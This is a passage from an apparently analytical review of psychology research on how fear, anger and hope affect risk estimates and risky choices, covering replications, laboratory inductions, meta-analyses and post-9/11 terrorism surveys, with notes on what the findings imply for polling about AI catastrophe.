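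A similar problem undermines the result for ambiguous events, because ambiguity and pleasantness were confounded in the list. Lu and colleagues asked their own participants how certain and how controllable each event was, and sorted the events again. Only four of the original seven ambiguous events stayed in that group, and all four were good events. Three others joined them: a job offer, an award and a divorce. Six of the seven ambiguous events were therefore good, compared with five of the 16 unambiguous ones. The result would otherwise matter a great deal for AI, because people disagree about whether anyone can control advanced AI, and the theory says that emotions should have most influence when control is open to interpretation.

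With this new sorting, the coefficient for anger was 0.63 for ambiguous events and effectively zero (0.04) for the rest. Lu and colleagues take this as support for the framework. But anger was associated with optimism about good events and not about bad ones, and the ambiguous events were almost all good, so their coefficient should be large even if ambiguity makes no difference. Separating the two explanations would require a list with many ambiguous bad events.

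Angry people may be pessimistic about bad events because such events are more likely to happen to them. In discussing their first study, Lerner and Keltner considered whether fearful people gave high estimates because they had lived through more danger. They replied that the evidence pointed the other way, since anger-prone people tend to lead risky lives. This was a reasonable defence of a study about national death counts, because a student's risky habits don't change how many Americans die of strokes. In the replication, however, people rated their *own* chances of being sued, getting divorced, having a drinking problem or being hurt in a car accident. Someone with a quick temper may have good reason to put those chances above average. If so, the answers for bad events would reflect self-knowledge, and they would neither support nor refute a theory about how anger distorts judgment.

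### Risk choices and hope

Lu and colleagues also repeated the disease problem, which they renamed the "pandemic problem". They multiplied the numbers of people by a thousand because they thought 600 deaths would seem too few for a pandemic after COVID-19. Angry people again leaned towards the gamble, while fearful people did not lean either way.

The correlation between fear and choosing the gamble was −.03, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −.10 to .04. Lu and colleagues had planned the survey to detect correlations as small as .12, and a reviewer suggested using this benchmark to test whether their null results were small enough to dismiss. In their *Reply to PCIRR S2 decision letter reviews #772*, they declined because they had not registered such a test, but noted that readers could compare the intervals with the benchmark themselves. The whole interval for this correlation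 lies between −.12 and .12. When anger and happiness are held constant, the interval is a little wider and reaches about −.15 standard deviations. A weak association therefore remains possible, but there is no sign of the clear caution that the 2001 article reported. In *Fear, Anger, and Risk Preference Reversals*, She, Eimontaite and colleagues (2017) had already described earlier findings on risky choice as contradictory and pointed out that they came from Western samples.

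The problem worked as it normally does, which makes the missing association with fear more believable. On the six-point scale, where higher numbers favour the gamble, the average answer was 2.80 when the problem described lives saved and 3.61 when it described deaths. That is a framing effect in the usual direction, and with 780 people it is far too large to be chance. The manuscript reports no framing effect and suggests that the real pandemic had changed how people read the problem, but this seems to be mistaken. Its regression estimated the effect for an imaginary person who scores zero on anger, fear and happiness, which is impossible because all of the scales start at 1.

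Fear and anger were both associated with higher estimates of the risk of bad events. Anger was also associated with riskier choices, but fear was not associated with safer ones. It would therefore be unwise to infer people's choices from their risk estimates, or their estimates from their choices.

The replication added a measure of hope. On Lerner and Keltner's account, hopeful people should resemble fearful people, at least in their judgments of ambiguous events. Instead, hope had the strongest correlation with optimism of the four emotions, at .48, and it was still associated with optimism about ambiguous events when the other three were held constant. Lu and colleagues describe this as a failure to find support for the framework, which understates the result, since the association was clearly in the opposite direction.

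Even so, it was not a very good test. Lu and colleagues used a scale by the psychologist C. R. Snyder, who defined hope as a sense of agency and planning how to reach one's goals. People who score high on it feel in control of their lives, so the appraisal-tendency framework would predict that they are optimistic, and they were. A proper test would measure hope in people who badly want something but can do nothing to bring it about, like the patient waiting for the laboratory to call.

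### Causes, and chances compared with other people's

None of these studies can show that an emotion changes a risk estimate. The researchers measured whether the two were correlated, so either could have caused the other, or a bad childhood could have caused both. It is also hard to say whether trait emotion is incidental. A person with heart disease in the family may be anxious partly because of it, and may rate a heart attack as likely for the same reason. The fear is then partly integral, and the high estimate may be accurate. Lerner and Keltner accepted that they would need to manipulate fear and anger to establish a cause.

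The comparative scale measures whether people think an event is more or less likely to happen to them than to their peers, not how likely they think it is. Suppose one man puts his own risk of a heart attack at 30 percent and his peers' at 40 percent, while another puts his own at 6 percent and his peers' at 5 percent. The first man is more optimistic on this scale, although his estimate of his own risk is five times as high. An emotion could also shift scores in the same direction by raising people's estimates of their own risk or by lowering their estimates of their peers' risk.

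On this scale, people compare their own risk with that of others their age, so it can't measure how likely they think it is that AI will kill everyone. Someone who puts the chance at 50 percent and someone who puts it at one in a thousand should both answer "the same", because everyone would die together. The scale could work for AI harms that affect only some people, such as losing a job to automation. It might even work for a disaster with survivors, if some people expect to be among them.

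Of these questionnaires, only the list of causes of death in the 2000 study asked about harm to the population at large rather than to the person answering. It is therefore the closest to a question about AI catastrophe, although it asked for yearly counts. Lu and colleagues did not repeat it, so the questionnaire evidence that anger goes with lower estimates of this kind comes from 97 students, with a t value of −2.00.

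## Laboratory experiments that induce fear or anger

To find out whether anger changes people's risk estimates, a researcher has to randomly choose whom to make angry. People with dangerous lives or anxious families should then be about equally common in every group, so those differences can't easily explain why the groups answer differently. Lerner and Keltner measured emotions in the earlier studies of *Fear, anger, and risk* and induced them in Study 4. Lu and colleagues left Study 4 out of their replication.

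The angry participants gave more optimistic risk estimates than the frightened ones, as angry people had in the questionnaire studies. Lerner and Keltner reported that appraisals of control, but not of certainty, *mediated* this effect, meaning that the emotions seemed to change risk estimates by changing how much control people saw.

### What a mediation test can establish

Suppose the angry group scores 1 point higher on optimism than the frightened group, and the researcher has also asked everyone how much control they see. A mediation test splits the 1-point gap into two parts:

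total effect = (a × b) + c′

Here *a* is the difference between the groups in perceived control, and *b* is the extra optimism that goes with each extra point of control among people in the same group. If the angry group is 1 point more optimistic and perceives 2 points more control, and each point of control goes with 0.3 points of optimism, then control accounts for 0.6 points of the gap in optimism. The remaining 0.4 points, written *c′*, arise in some other way.

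The experiment supports *a* much better than *b*. Participants are randomly assigned to the anger induction, so a difference in perceived control is an effect of the induction. But perceived control is not randomly assigned among the angry participants, so *b* is a correlation and has the same weaknesses as the correlations in the questionnaire studies. Feeling in control may make people optimistic, but the results would look the same if anger made people optimistic for some unrelated reason and people who expected things to go well then said that they were in control. The two questions may also overlap so much in meaning that a positive answer to one nearly commits a person to a positive answer to the other.

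A researcher could address this by changing participants' sense of control directly, for instance by making some angry participants feel powerless and checking whether their optimism disappears. Without such an experiment, Study 4 makes control a plausible explanation but doesn't confirm it.

The result for certainty needs similar care. If an induction really doesn't change how certain people feel, certainty can't explain why their estimates changed. But a mediation test can also fail because the questions about certainty were poor or the sample was too small. The null result is believable here mostly because certainty was already a doubtful explanation, and accepting it means the theory has to rely on control.

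### How researchers make people afraid or angry

One common method is to have people recall a time they felt the emotion. In *Revisiting the Effects of Anger on Risk-Taking*, Ferrer, Maclay and colleagues (2017) asked participants to write in detail about an incident that had made them angry, then showed them a clip from the film *My Bodyguard*. A neutral group wrote about what they usually did in the evening and watched a clip about the Great Barrier Reef. Other researchers use photographs, music or imagined scenes.

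*The influence of fear on risk taking* (Wake, Wormwood and Satpute, 2020) is a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, of 50 articles published before late April 2018. Of the 52 results from experiments that induced fear, 16 used personal memories to induce it, more than used any other method. The size of fear's effect on risk taking differed between methods, but Wake and colleagues thought this was probably due to a single study that made participants expect other people to judge them.

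Inducing one emotion alone is very hard. Matsumoto and Wilson (2022), in *Effects of multiple discrete emotions on risk-taking propensity*, used photographs that earlier studies had found to produce particular emotions. Their anger photographs raised anger most, but they also raised fear, disgust, surprise, sadness and shame. Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge that their anger induction also made people somewhat sadder. If angry participants give unusual answers, the anger may not be the cause. This is a particular problem for a theory that predicts opposite effects of fear and anger, because when an anger induction also frightens people, the two effects should partly cancel out.

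Researchers check whether an induction worked by asking participants how they feel, but asking either before or after the risk questions has drawbacks. If they ask before, participants may guess the purpose of the study, or may notice where their feelings came from and discount them. If they ask afterwards, the feelings may have faded, or winning money may have changed them. In their first experiment, Ferrer and colleagues asked only 14 randomly chosen participants, at the end. The angry group was clearly angrier than the rest. The sad group was not reliably sadder than the angry group, but 14 people are too few to tell whether the two groups really differed.

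A further problem with studies that people complete at home is that participants can take a break between the emotion induction and the task. In pilot tests for their later balloon experiment, Matsumoto and Wilson found that people could comfortably finish everything in 50 minutes. But in the first of the two studies, participants took an average of 156 minutes over the first part alone, so some of them presumably took a break between the frightening photographs and the game. The researchers dropped anyone who took more than an hour in total, which reduced the sample from 311 to 236.

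### The missing neutral group

Many experiments compare frightened people with angry people and include nobody who is calm. Suppose that the frightened group puts the chance of some disaster at 30 percent on average and the angry group puts it at 20 percent. What this means depends on what a calm group would have said:

| Average in a calm group | Effect of fear | Effect of anger |
|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | Raises the estimate | Lowers the estimate |
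| 20 percent | Raises the estimate | None |
| 30 percent | None | Lowers the estimate |
| 15 percent | Raises the estimate | Raises the estimate, but by less |

Lerner and Keltner predict the pattern in the top row. A defender of the valence view would expect the pattern in the bottom row if fear were more unpleasant or more intense than anger. A gap between fear and anger is therefore compatible with both theories, and even with anger having no effect.

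Researchers sometimes describe a difference between angry and fearful participants as an effect of anger. Ferrer and colleagues, for example, cite an earlier gambling experiment as a case in which anger increased risk-taking "as compared to fear". The same difference would appear if fear had made people cautious and anger had no effect.

### Lotteries, balloons and other people

The theory is mainly about risk estimates, but experimenters have studied risk choices more often. Wake and colleagues found 73 results on choices, from 44 separate samples, and 63 on risk estimation, from 24 samples. They count judgments of how bad an outcome would be, as well as how likely it is, as risk estimation. Only 43 results, from 19 samples, concern likelihood. All these counts include questionnaire studies of trait fear, so there must be even fewer experiments that induced fear and then had participants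 estimate a probability.

Ferrer and colleagues cite an experiment by Kugler, Connolly and Ordóñez (2012), reported in *Emotion, Decision, and Risk*. Earlier studies of this kind used hypothetical rewards, but Kugler and colleagues paid out substantial amounts of real money. Participants did a writing task meant to make them afraid or angry, then chose between lotteries. Frightened participants were more cautious than angry ones, as the theory predicts.

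In a second experiment, the risk came from another person, whose choice helped determine the payoff. According to Wake and colleagues, participants could secure a safe sum only by refusing to cooperate with that person. This time the frightened participants were substantially less cautious than the angry ones. Kugler and colleagues then ran a third experiment with the same options and payoffs but replaced the other person with a lottery, and the frightened participants were again more cautious than the angry ones. So the reversal in the second experiment must have had something to do with betting on a person.

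One explanation is that angry people see others as responsible for bad events and so are reluctant to rely on them. Another is that frightened people want an ally. Neither would fit easily with a rule that anger makes people bold and fear makes them timid. The choice also involved two kinds of risk, because a player who took the safe money risked offending the other person. The frightened participants may have been avoiding that social risk, in which case they were still being cautious.

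Kugler and colleagues also report that the emotions changed people's willingness to take a risk, but not their judgments of how much risk there was. This result fits better with the rival idea that emotions prepare people to act than with the appraisal-tendency account.

Whether AI causes a catastrophe depends heavily on what developers and governments do, so judging the risk is more like betting on people than on a lottery. The experiment measured choices, not estimates, but it gives some support to the idea that anger could reduce trust in the people in charge of AI.

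Baumann and DeSteno's *Context explains divergent effects of anger on risk taking* (2012) also argues that the effect of anger depends on the situation. Wake and colleagues cite it as an example of this.

### Angry men and angry women

In three experiments, Ferrer and colleagues compared how angry and calm people played a version of the balloon game in which each pump earned five cents. The risk-taking score combined the number of pumps with the player's winnings, so it depended partly on luck.

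The first experiment, with 106 students, also included a sad group. Sad participants took about as many risks as neutral ones, and angry participants took more risks than the other two groups combined. This counts against the idea that any bad mood has the same effect. There was no sign that anger affected men and women differently, though earlier work had suggested that it makes only men take risks.

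In the second and third experiments, with 64 and 78 people, the angry and neutral groups did not differ overall, but men and women reacted differently to anger. In the second, angry women took fewer risks than neutral women, while the men's increase was too small to distinguish from chance. In the third, angry men took more risks than neutral men, and the women showed no reliable change.

Ferrer and colleagues then pooled the three experiments in a small meta-analysis. They measured effects as *d*, the difference between the angry and neutral groups in standard deviations:

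| Participants | Effect of anger on risk-taking (d) | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.17 | −0.31 to 0.65 |
| Men | 0.54 | 0.13 to 0.94 |
| Women | −0.21 | −0.93 to 0.52 |

The overall effect of anger could be anything from a modest reduction in risk-taking to a fairly large increase. The evidence that men and women differ is not strong either (p = .042), and it comes from two of the three experiments. The men didn't report more anger than the women, so greater anger doesn't explain the difference. Ferrer and colleagues suggest that angry women may feel less certain and less in control than angry men. This would make the difference consistent with the appraisal-tendency account, but they did not measure those appraisals.

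The game rewarded people who kept pumping, so the angry men earned more than the calm ones. An incidental emotion can therefore push people towards a better decision, even though it is irrelevant to that decision.

These experiments provide little evidence about how anger affects risk estimates. Ferrer and colleagues point out that earlier studies of risk estimates had not looked for differences between men and women, and that people may think more deliberately when asked how likely something is than when learning a game by feel. Anger might therefore lower risk estimates in both men and women even if it leads only men to take more risks.

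### The pooled results for fear

Wake and colleagues expressed each result as a correlation, which was positive when more fear went with safer choices or higher risk estimates. The average was r = .22, which they describe as small to moderate. If every study had compared equal-sized groups of frightened and calm people, this would mean that about 67 percent of the frightened people were more cautious than the average calm person, compared with 50 percent if fear made no difference.

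The individual results ranged from −.52 to .84, far more widely than chance would explain. Four of the 136 results were statistically significant in the opposite direction to the one predicted. Wake and colleagues compared different kinds of study to look for the source of this variation. The figures below are simple averages, so they differ slightly from the overall estimate, which comes from a statistical model.

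| Kind of study | Results | Average r | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk choices | 73 | .19 | .27 |
| Risk estimation | 63 | .17 | .12 |
| Induced fear | 52 | .15 | .20 |
| Trait fear, ordinary participants | 65 | .16 | .19 |
| Trait fear, patients with anxiety or related disorders | 19 | .33 | .27 |
| Real stakes, such as money | 42 | .30 | .28 |
| No real stakes | 94 | .16 | .16 |
| Comparison with a neutral group | 44 | .25 | .22 |
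| Comparison with an angry group | 15 | .13 | .21 |

The average result is almost the same for choices and estimates, but the results for estimates vary much less. Most of them lie between about .05 and .29, while the results for choices range from −.52 to .84. This is encouraging for Lerner and Keltner's theory, whose clearest prediction is about estimates. Smaller samples and the variety of games that researchers have used may account for some of the extra variation in choices.

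The effect was larger in clinical samples and when something real was at stake. Most people who answer a poll about AI are not patients, and they are not paid for good answers. An average effect of around .15 is therefore a more realistic guide than .22 to how much fear might affect their answers, and even that assumes that fear affects judgments of AI catastrophe in the same way as judgments of car accidents.

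In the pooled results, frightened people differed less from angry people (an average of .13) than from people in a neutral group (.25). The opposite should happen if anger lowers risk estimates and makes people bolder. The difference between the two averages is not statistically reliable (p = .20), and the 15 comparisons with angry people probably include Kugler and colleagues' reversed result, which would pull that average down. Still, these figures do not support the claim that anger has the opposite effect to fear. They are more consistent with anger having a weaker version of the same effect.

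Wake and colleagues also checked whether stronger fear had stronger effects. In the 53 results with the necessary data, the size of the difference in reported fear had almost no correlation with the size of the difference in risk-taking or risk estimates (r = .11). With so few results, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −.17 to .37, so a modest relationship is still possible. But if fear causes the effect, the effect would probably be larger where people are more afraid.

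### Results that do not fit

Matsumoto and Wilson's 2022 experiment included a neutral group and compared five emotions on the same measure. After viewing photographs, 307 students rated how likely they were to do various risky things. The frightened and sad students, taken together, gave higher ratings than the angry and disgusted students. On the appraisal-tendency account, fear should have made people more cautious than anger did.

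Most of that difference came from sadness and disgust. Fear and anger averaged nearly the same on the researchers' scale, at 0.26 and 0.19, while sadness averaged 0.52, disgust −0.08 and the neutral group 0.12. So the experiment is better described as failing to find the predicted gap between fear and anger than as reversing it. The result also applies only to ethical and health risks, because the students' ratings of financial, social and recreational risks showed no significant effects.

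Matsumoto and Wilson also claimed that emotions in general make people more willing to take risks. This result appeared only after they removed everyone who had not felt more of the intended emotion. It came mainly from the neutral group, whose average fell from 0.12 to −0.68, while the averages for fear and anger hardly changed. The neutral group's standard error more than doubled, which suggests that few of its participants were left. Removing people after random assignment also means that the groups may no longer be comparable.

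An experiment at the University of Nottingham produced a more troubling result for the theory. In *Do emotional carryover effects carry over?*, Masters, Lloyd and Starmer (2024) tested whether the effects of artificially induced emotions also occur with the messier emotions that real events provoke. They divided 186 students into three groups. One watched footage of the Great Barrier Reef, and another watched a tense scene from *The Shining* in which a boy looks for his mother in an empty corridor. The third watched 1990s news reports about BSE, the cattle disease that can cause a fatal brain disease in people who eat infected beef.

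Each student then valued two lotteries with a £12 prize. In one, they drew a disc from a bag that they knew contained 10 red and 10 blue discs. In the other, they didn't know the proportions, which economists call *ambiguity*. For each lottery, the students made 25 choices between playing it and taking a certain payment, which rose from £3 to £9. The payment at which they switched showed how much the lottery was worth to them.

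*The Shining* raised fear by about 2.2 points on a scale from 0 to 8 without significantly raising anger or disgust, but it did not significantly lower the value that students put on either lottery. Although the BSE reports raised fear less than half as much, and also raised disgust and other unpleasant feelings, they had a larger effect on the valuations. Students who had watched them valued the ambiguous lottery at about 59p less than the neutral group did (p = .034). They also valued the lottery with known odds at 48p less, but this difference was not significant.

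After the BSE reports, men valued the ambiguous lottery at £1.18 less than men in the neutral group did, while women's valuations barely changed, even though the women had reported somewhat stronger emotions. Masters and colleagues ran a mediation analysis with ten groups of emotions and found no link between reported fear and valuations after *The Shining*, and no reliable link between any emotion and valuations after the BSE reports. They conclude that specific emotions may not drive such effects.

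That conclusion may be too strong. The students reported their feelings from memory, after valuing the lotteries, and such noisy answers would hide a real link. The lack of a detected effect of *The Shining* on the lottery with known odds is also weaker evidence against an effect than it seems. Based on the reported p value, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a drop of about 67p to a rise of about 35p, a range that includes an effect of the average size that Wake and colleagues found.

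Still, the purer fear induction had the weaker effect, which is a problem for the theory. Masters and colleagues had chosen BSE partly because they expected it to provoke anger at the beef industry, but reported anger did not rise. The experiment also had no angry group, so it tests only the theory's predictions about fear. Its most useful lesson for AI may be that alarming news about a technology or an industry can produce a mixture of feelings whose effects we can't predict from fear alone.

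### Small samples and unpublished results

An average correlation of .15 for induced fear corresponds to a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations between two equal groups. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that small, an experiment needs about 175 people in each group. The Nottingham experiment had about 62 in each, and Matsumoto and Wilson's 2022 experiment had about 50. Ferrer and colleagues' second experiment had 30 women in total in its angry and neutral groups.

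Small experiments miss real effects and exaggerate the ones they find. In Ferrer and colleagues' third experiment, which included 38 men, the difference between angry and neutral men had to exceed about two-thirds of a standard deviation to be significant. The observed difference was 0.75 standard deviations. If the true effect were half that size, the experiment could have produced a significant result only by overestimating it. When journals prefer significant results, they publish these overestimates, and the average across published studies is too high.

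In one of two checks for publication bias, Wake and colleagues calculated that it would take 10,264 unpublished studies with null results to make their average effect statistically insignificant. This calculation assumes that the missing studies found no effect on average. If some had found the opposite effect, fewer would be enough. The calculation also concerns only whether the average differs from zero, and the reported average of .22 could be too high even if far fewer studies were missing.

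They also drew a *p-curve*, which shows how the p values of significant results are distributed. If researchers had been adjusting their analyses to make null results significant, many p values would lie just below .05. Instead, very small values were the most common, which is good evidence that fear and caution are related in at least some of these studies. But a p-curve leaves out every result that failed to reach significance, so it can't show how many such results researchers never published.

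Ferrer and colleagues pooled only six effect sizes for anger, one for men and one for women in each experiment, which is too few for similar checks. The team published two experiments in which anger had no overall effect, and a pooled estimate that was not significant either. These results make it less likely that the team reported selectively in favour of the theory of Lerner, who was one of its members.

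## National experiments and surveys on terrorism and war

Most of the laboratory experiments used a few dozen students per group and risks that meant little to them. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Americans faced a danger that frightened and angered them, and nobody knew how likely another attack was. Lerner, Roxana Gonzalez, Deborah Small and Baruch Fischhoff used that situation to test the appraisal-tendency account on a national sample in *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (2003).

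### The 2001 experiment

The researchers questioned 973 Americans aged 13 to 88, drawn from a panel of 75,000 households that a survey company had recruited by dialling random telephone numbers. The sample roughly matched the census. *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (Carpenter, 2003) reports that the researchers first measured these people's fear and anger a few weeks after the attacks of 11 September. They ran the experiment in November.

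In the survey that Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues (2003) describe in *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center*, each participant randomly received an anger, fear or sadness version. Participants wrote about the aspect of the attacks that made them most angry, afraid or sad, in enough detail that a reader might come to feel the same. They then saw a picture and heard an audio clip. The anger group's material showed people in an Arab country celebrating the attacks, the fear group's warned of anthrax and bioterrorism, and the sadness group's featured a pregnant widow whose husband had died in the World Trade Center.

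Participants then estimated the probability of eight events in the next 12 months, first for themselves and then for the "average American". Five events concerned terrorism: being hurt in an attack, having trouble sleeping because of the situation, travelling less than usual, screening mail for suspicious items, and taking antibiotics against anthrax. The other three were the routine risks of getting the flu, being the victim of a violent crime other than terrorism, and dying from any cause.

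Lerner and colleagues reported that fear raised risk estimates and plans to take precautions, while anger lowered both. They reported this pattern both for the emotions they induced and for those people already felt. Each group had more than 300 members, enough to detect an average effect of induced fear.

But there was no neutral control group. Small, Lerner and Fischhoff (2006), in *Emotion Priming and Attributions for Terrorism*, an article on how anger affects people's explanations of the attacks, say that nobody could have evoked neutral feelings about such an event. That is probably true, but without a neutral group we can't tell whether the induced anger lowered risk estimates at all.

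The induction also made only a small difference to how angry people felt. On a scale from 0 to 8, anger averaged 5.40 in the anger group and 4.82 in the sadness group. Anger was already the most common reaction to the attacks, so the sadness group was angry too.

The emotions people already felt provide separate evidence. The researchers measured them weeks before the estimates, but this order does not prove that the emotions influenced the estimates. Someone who had concluded in September that more attacks were coming would have been afraid then, and would still have given a high estimate in November.

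### Terror risks and routine risks

As Small and colleagues note, the induced emotions were integral for the terror risks, because people felt afraid of or angry about the thing they were judging. This makes the experiment more realistic than one with unrelated film clips, since most people who judge a frightening risk are afraid of that risk, but it also makes the result harder to interpret.

One difficulty is that the news material differed in content as well as emotion. The fear group had just heard a warning about anthrax when it estimated the chances of screening mail and of taking antibiotics against anthrax, while the anger group's material was about the attacks that had already happened. Even a calm person might raise those estimates after hearing the anthrax warning.

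Most of the terror items are also odd measures of risk. Only one, being hurt in an attack, describes something terrorists would do to the participant. Trouble sleeping is a symptom, and the other three are precautions. A participant who gives an 80 percent chance of screening the mail is mostly reporting a plan, and a frightened person could plan more precautions without thinking an attack more likely.

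The routine risks are a better test of whether emotion carries over, because a clip about bioterrorism contains no information about burglars. Carpenter reports that fear made participants more pessimistic about being hurt or dying even from causes unrelated to terrorism. This result matters most for Lerner and Keltner's theory, but it rests on only three items, and "dying from any cause" could include deaths from terrorism.

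The evidence on anger and unrelated risks is more general. One of the researchers, quoted in *Security Perception* (Schneier, 2008), says that people who saw the anger clip were more optimistic about their own future, the country's and the world's. A judgment about the world's future is closer to a judgment about AI catastrophe than one about catching flu is, but it is also vaguer.

By contrast, people living within 100 miles of the World Trade Center gave higher estimates than people further away for the terror risks but not for the routine ones. Fischhoff and colleagues concluded that worry about terrorism had not spilled over to other dangers, although the newspaper experiments might have led them to expect that it would. This is weak evidence against emotional carry-over, however, because people near New York did not report stronger emotions than anyone else, and so had no extra fear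 to carry over.

### Less pessimistic, but still far too high

On average, participants put their own chance of being hurt in a terrorist attack within a year at about 20 percent, and the average American's at about 48 percent. Because the participants were a representative sample, the two figures should have been close. People often think they are safer than others like them, and here the difference was about 28 percentage points.

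Both figures were also far too high. Lerner told the *Washington Post* that even 20 percent would have required an 11 September "every day and then some" (Vedantam, 2003, *More Afraid Than We Should Be*). That is an understatement, because 20 percent of the US population of about 285 million would have been 57 million casualties in a year, or about 156,000 a day. The 11 September attacks killed nearly 3,000 people and injured thousands more.

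The angry participants were therefore less wrong than the frightened ones, but both groups greatly overestimated the risk. The country had no major attack in the following year, and almost everyone's estimate was too high, so anything that lowered estimates would have made them more accurate. If people had been underestimating the danger, anger would have made them less accurate. Fischhoff and colleagues caution that the outcome does not show who had reasoned better in November 2001, which would require an analysis of the risk at the time.

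This limits what we can learn from the experiment about AI catastrophe. Even if anger lowers people's estimates of the risk, we can't say whether angry people's estimates are more accurate.

Americans have continued to overestimate their risk from terrorism since 2001. In *Putting Terror in Its Place* (2022), Silverman, Kent and Gelpi estimate an American's yearly chance of dying in a terrorist attack at roughly 1 in 3.5 million. Yet more than 40 percent of Americans consistently say that they or their relatives are likely to be victims.

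Many participants in 2001 answered exactly 50 percent, which can mean "I don't know" or "I'd rather not think about it", so some of the high answers may not have been estimates.

| Chance of being hurt in a terror attack | Within 100 miles of the World Trade Center | Further away |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 30.6 percent | 19.7 percent |
| Median answer | 30.7 percent | 10 percent |
| People who answered exactly 50 percent | 43.6 percent | 19.9 percent |

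Without the answers of exactly 50, the averages fall to about 16 percent near New York and 12 percent elsewhere. Most of the difference between the two areas disappears, so it came largely from how many people said "fifty-fifty".

If fear makes people feel uncertain, it may also make them more likely to answer 50%. Most other answers were much lower, so a few more 50s in the fear group would raise its average even if fear had not made anyone think an attack was more likely. A poll that asks for the probability of AI catastrophe as a percentage has the same problem.

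### The gap between men and women

Women gave higher estimates than men, by 9.7 percentage points for the terror risks and 2.9 for the routine ones, with age, race, party and distance from New York held constant. Women had tended to react to the attacks with more fear and men with more anger. Lerner and colleagues reported that these differences in emotion explained 60 to 80 percent of the gap between the sexes, so a 10-point gap would shrink to between 2 and 4 points among men and women who felt the same emotions.

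If that is right, it could help explain why men and women differ over other dangers, including AI. But in another analysis of the same survey, Fischhoff and colleagues found that gender did not predict how much fear, anger or sadness people reported. This is hard to reconcile with the explanation, because emotion can explain a difference between men and women only if they differ in emotion.

The most likely explanation is that the two analyses used different measures. Participants reported at the end of the survey how they had felt during the writing task and the clip. By then men and women had been through the same induction, which may have evened out differences that existed in September. The 60 to 80 percent figure could still hold for the emotions people had before the experiment, though it would rest on correlations.

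The gap between men and women varied with distance from New York, which also suggests that emotion is not the whole explanation. Near New York, men's average estimate for the terror risks was 37.4 percent and women's was 41.6 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. Further away, women gave higher estimates than men for every terror risk, because men's estimates were much lower there. These men did not report more anger than men near New York, so anger doesn't explain their lower estimates.

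### The same people a year later

In November and December 2002, the researchers invited 869 of the original participants to a second survey, and 582 took part. According to *Evaluating the Success of Terror Risk Communications* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003), a random half of the participants reread the passage they had written in 2001 about what made them angry, afraid or sad, then saw a picture and heard a clip chosen to evoke the same emotion. The other half went straight to the questions.

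Medical News Today's *Emotions continue to influence Americans' reaction to 9/11* (2005) reports that fear was again associated with more pessimism about future attacks and anger with more optimism. Overall, people thought attacks were less likely than they had in 2001. In *Evolving Judgments of Terror Risks*, Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues (2005) found that changes in people's estimates were consistent with the experiences those people reported, so emotion was not the only influence on the estimates.

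The second survey is only a partial replication of the first. Participants reread the passages they had written in 2001, so those in the anger group were in it again. If by chance that group contained more optimists in 2001, it probably did in 2002 as well. A new sample would have been a stronger test.

Participants also recalled their estimates from the year before and remembered them as lower than they had been. This is an example of hindsight bias, the tendency to think that one saw things coming. Emotion affected these memories too, with angry participants remembering having been more optimistic and frightened ones more pessimistic. So if people say they used to worry less about something, their present mood may be part of the reason.

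The survey also asked whether people agreed with seven statements, such as that anthrax spreads easily from person to person and that people would panic after a radioactive "dirty bomb". Agreement did not differ significantly between the emotion conditions. With fewer than 100 people in each emotion group, the survey could have missed small differences. But the result makes sense if emotions mainly affect answers that people have to guess, since a person may already know whether anthrax is contagious.

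Based on the results, Fischhoff warned that people who let themselves become angry may exaggerate the chances that anti-terrorism programmes will succeed.

### A Canadian test with unrelated films

In 2006, Mandel and Vartanian, two researchers in Toronto, ran an experiment that included a calm group, which the American experiment had lacked, and induced emotions unrelated to terrorism (*Bush v. Bin Laden*, 2010). Each of the 120 students watched a clip from *The Silence of the Lambs* to induce fear, a clip from *My Bodyguard* to induce anger, or a film of abstract shapes. Then, in what they thought was a separate study, they looked at a picture of either George W. Bush or Osama bin Laden and rated how he made them feel and how much he threatened security and people's rights, in Canada and in the world.

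The films induced the intended emotions. Anger averaged 5.43 after the anger clip and 1.13 after the shapes, a much larger difference than in the national experiment. But neither fear nor anger changed how threatening the students found Bush or bin Laden.

This result is weak evidence against the appraisal-tendency account. With about 40 students in each group, the experiment had roughly a one-in-four chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. The students also rated their feelings before they judged the threat, which may have weakened the effect. A rating of how threatening someone is depends partly on how much harm he could do and perhaps on how much the rater dislikes him, so it is not an estimate of probability.

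General unpleasantness predicted perceived threat somewhat better. Students who felt worse overall after the film saw slightly more threat (r = .24), while pleasant feelings made no difference. A mediation analysis suggested that these students also felt worse about the man in the picture, Bush or bin Laden, and that this accounted for most of the link. Each extra point of bad feeling went with 0.16 points of perceived threat, of which about 0.12 (0.36 × 0.34) was explained by feelings about the man. The remaining 0.04 was not statistically reliable.

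The study did not assign students to feel generally bad, so this apparent support for the valence view may arise because some people give higher numbers whenever a questionnaire asks about something unpleasant. An earlier abstract of the study reported the link only for students who had judged Bush, whereas the published article reported no difference between the two men.

Mandel and Vartanian suspected that the American results arose mainly because fear raised estimates, not because anger lowered them. They cite a 2006 study of reactions to scenarios about terrorism and natural disasters. With the other emotion held constant, fear was associated with higher estimates of the risk of death, while anger was unrelated to the estimates. This agrees with the pooled laboratory results. Men and women in Toronto saw about the same amount of threat, unlike those in the American survey.

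### Anger, anxiety and support for war

Among the 2001 participants, anger increased support for deporting foreigners without valid visas, and fear increased support for conciliatory policies such as better relations with the Muslim world. These differences remained when the researchers controlled for political leaning.

So the participants who saw less danger wanted tougher measures. If people chose policies only by how large they thought the threat was, these participants would have wanted milder measures. A pollster who found that angry people wanted harsh rules for AI companies could not infer from this that they thought an AI catastrophe was likely.

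In *Threat, Anxiety, and Support of Antiterrorism Policies*, Huddy, Feldman and colleagues (2005) used a national telephone survey to distinguish how threatening people found terrorism from how anxious they felt about it. People who perceived more threat had a stronger desire for retaliation. More anxious people were more averse to risk, which could reduce their support for dangerous military action. This is a problem for any account in which fear affects politics only by raising risk estimates. If anxious people thought attacks were more likely, and that belief made people want to retaliate, anxious people should have wanted retaliation more.

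Fear may raise a person's estimates of two separate risks, that of another attack and that of a war going badly. Huddy, Feldman and Cassese (2007), in *On the Distinct Political Effects of Anxiety and Anger*, examined anger and anxiety as separate reactions to the Iraq war, and considered both the risks people saw in the war and their support for it. Such evidence complements studies that induce emotion with film clips, because people felt these emotions about a real decision and had had time to think about it.

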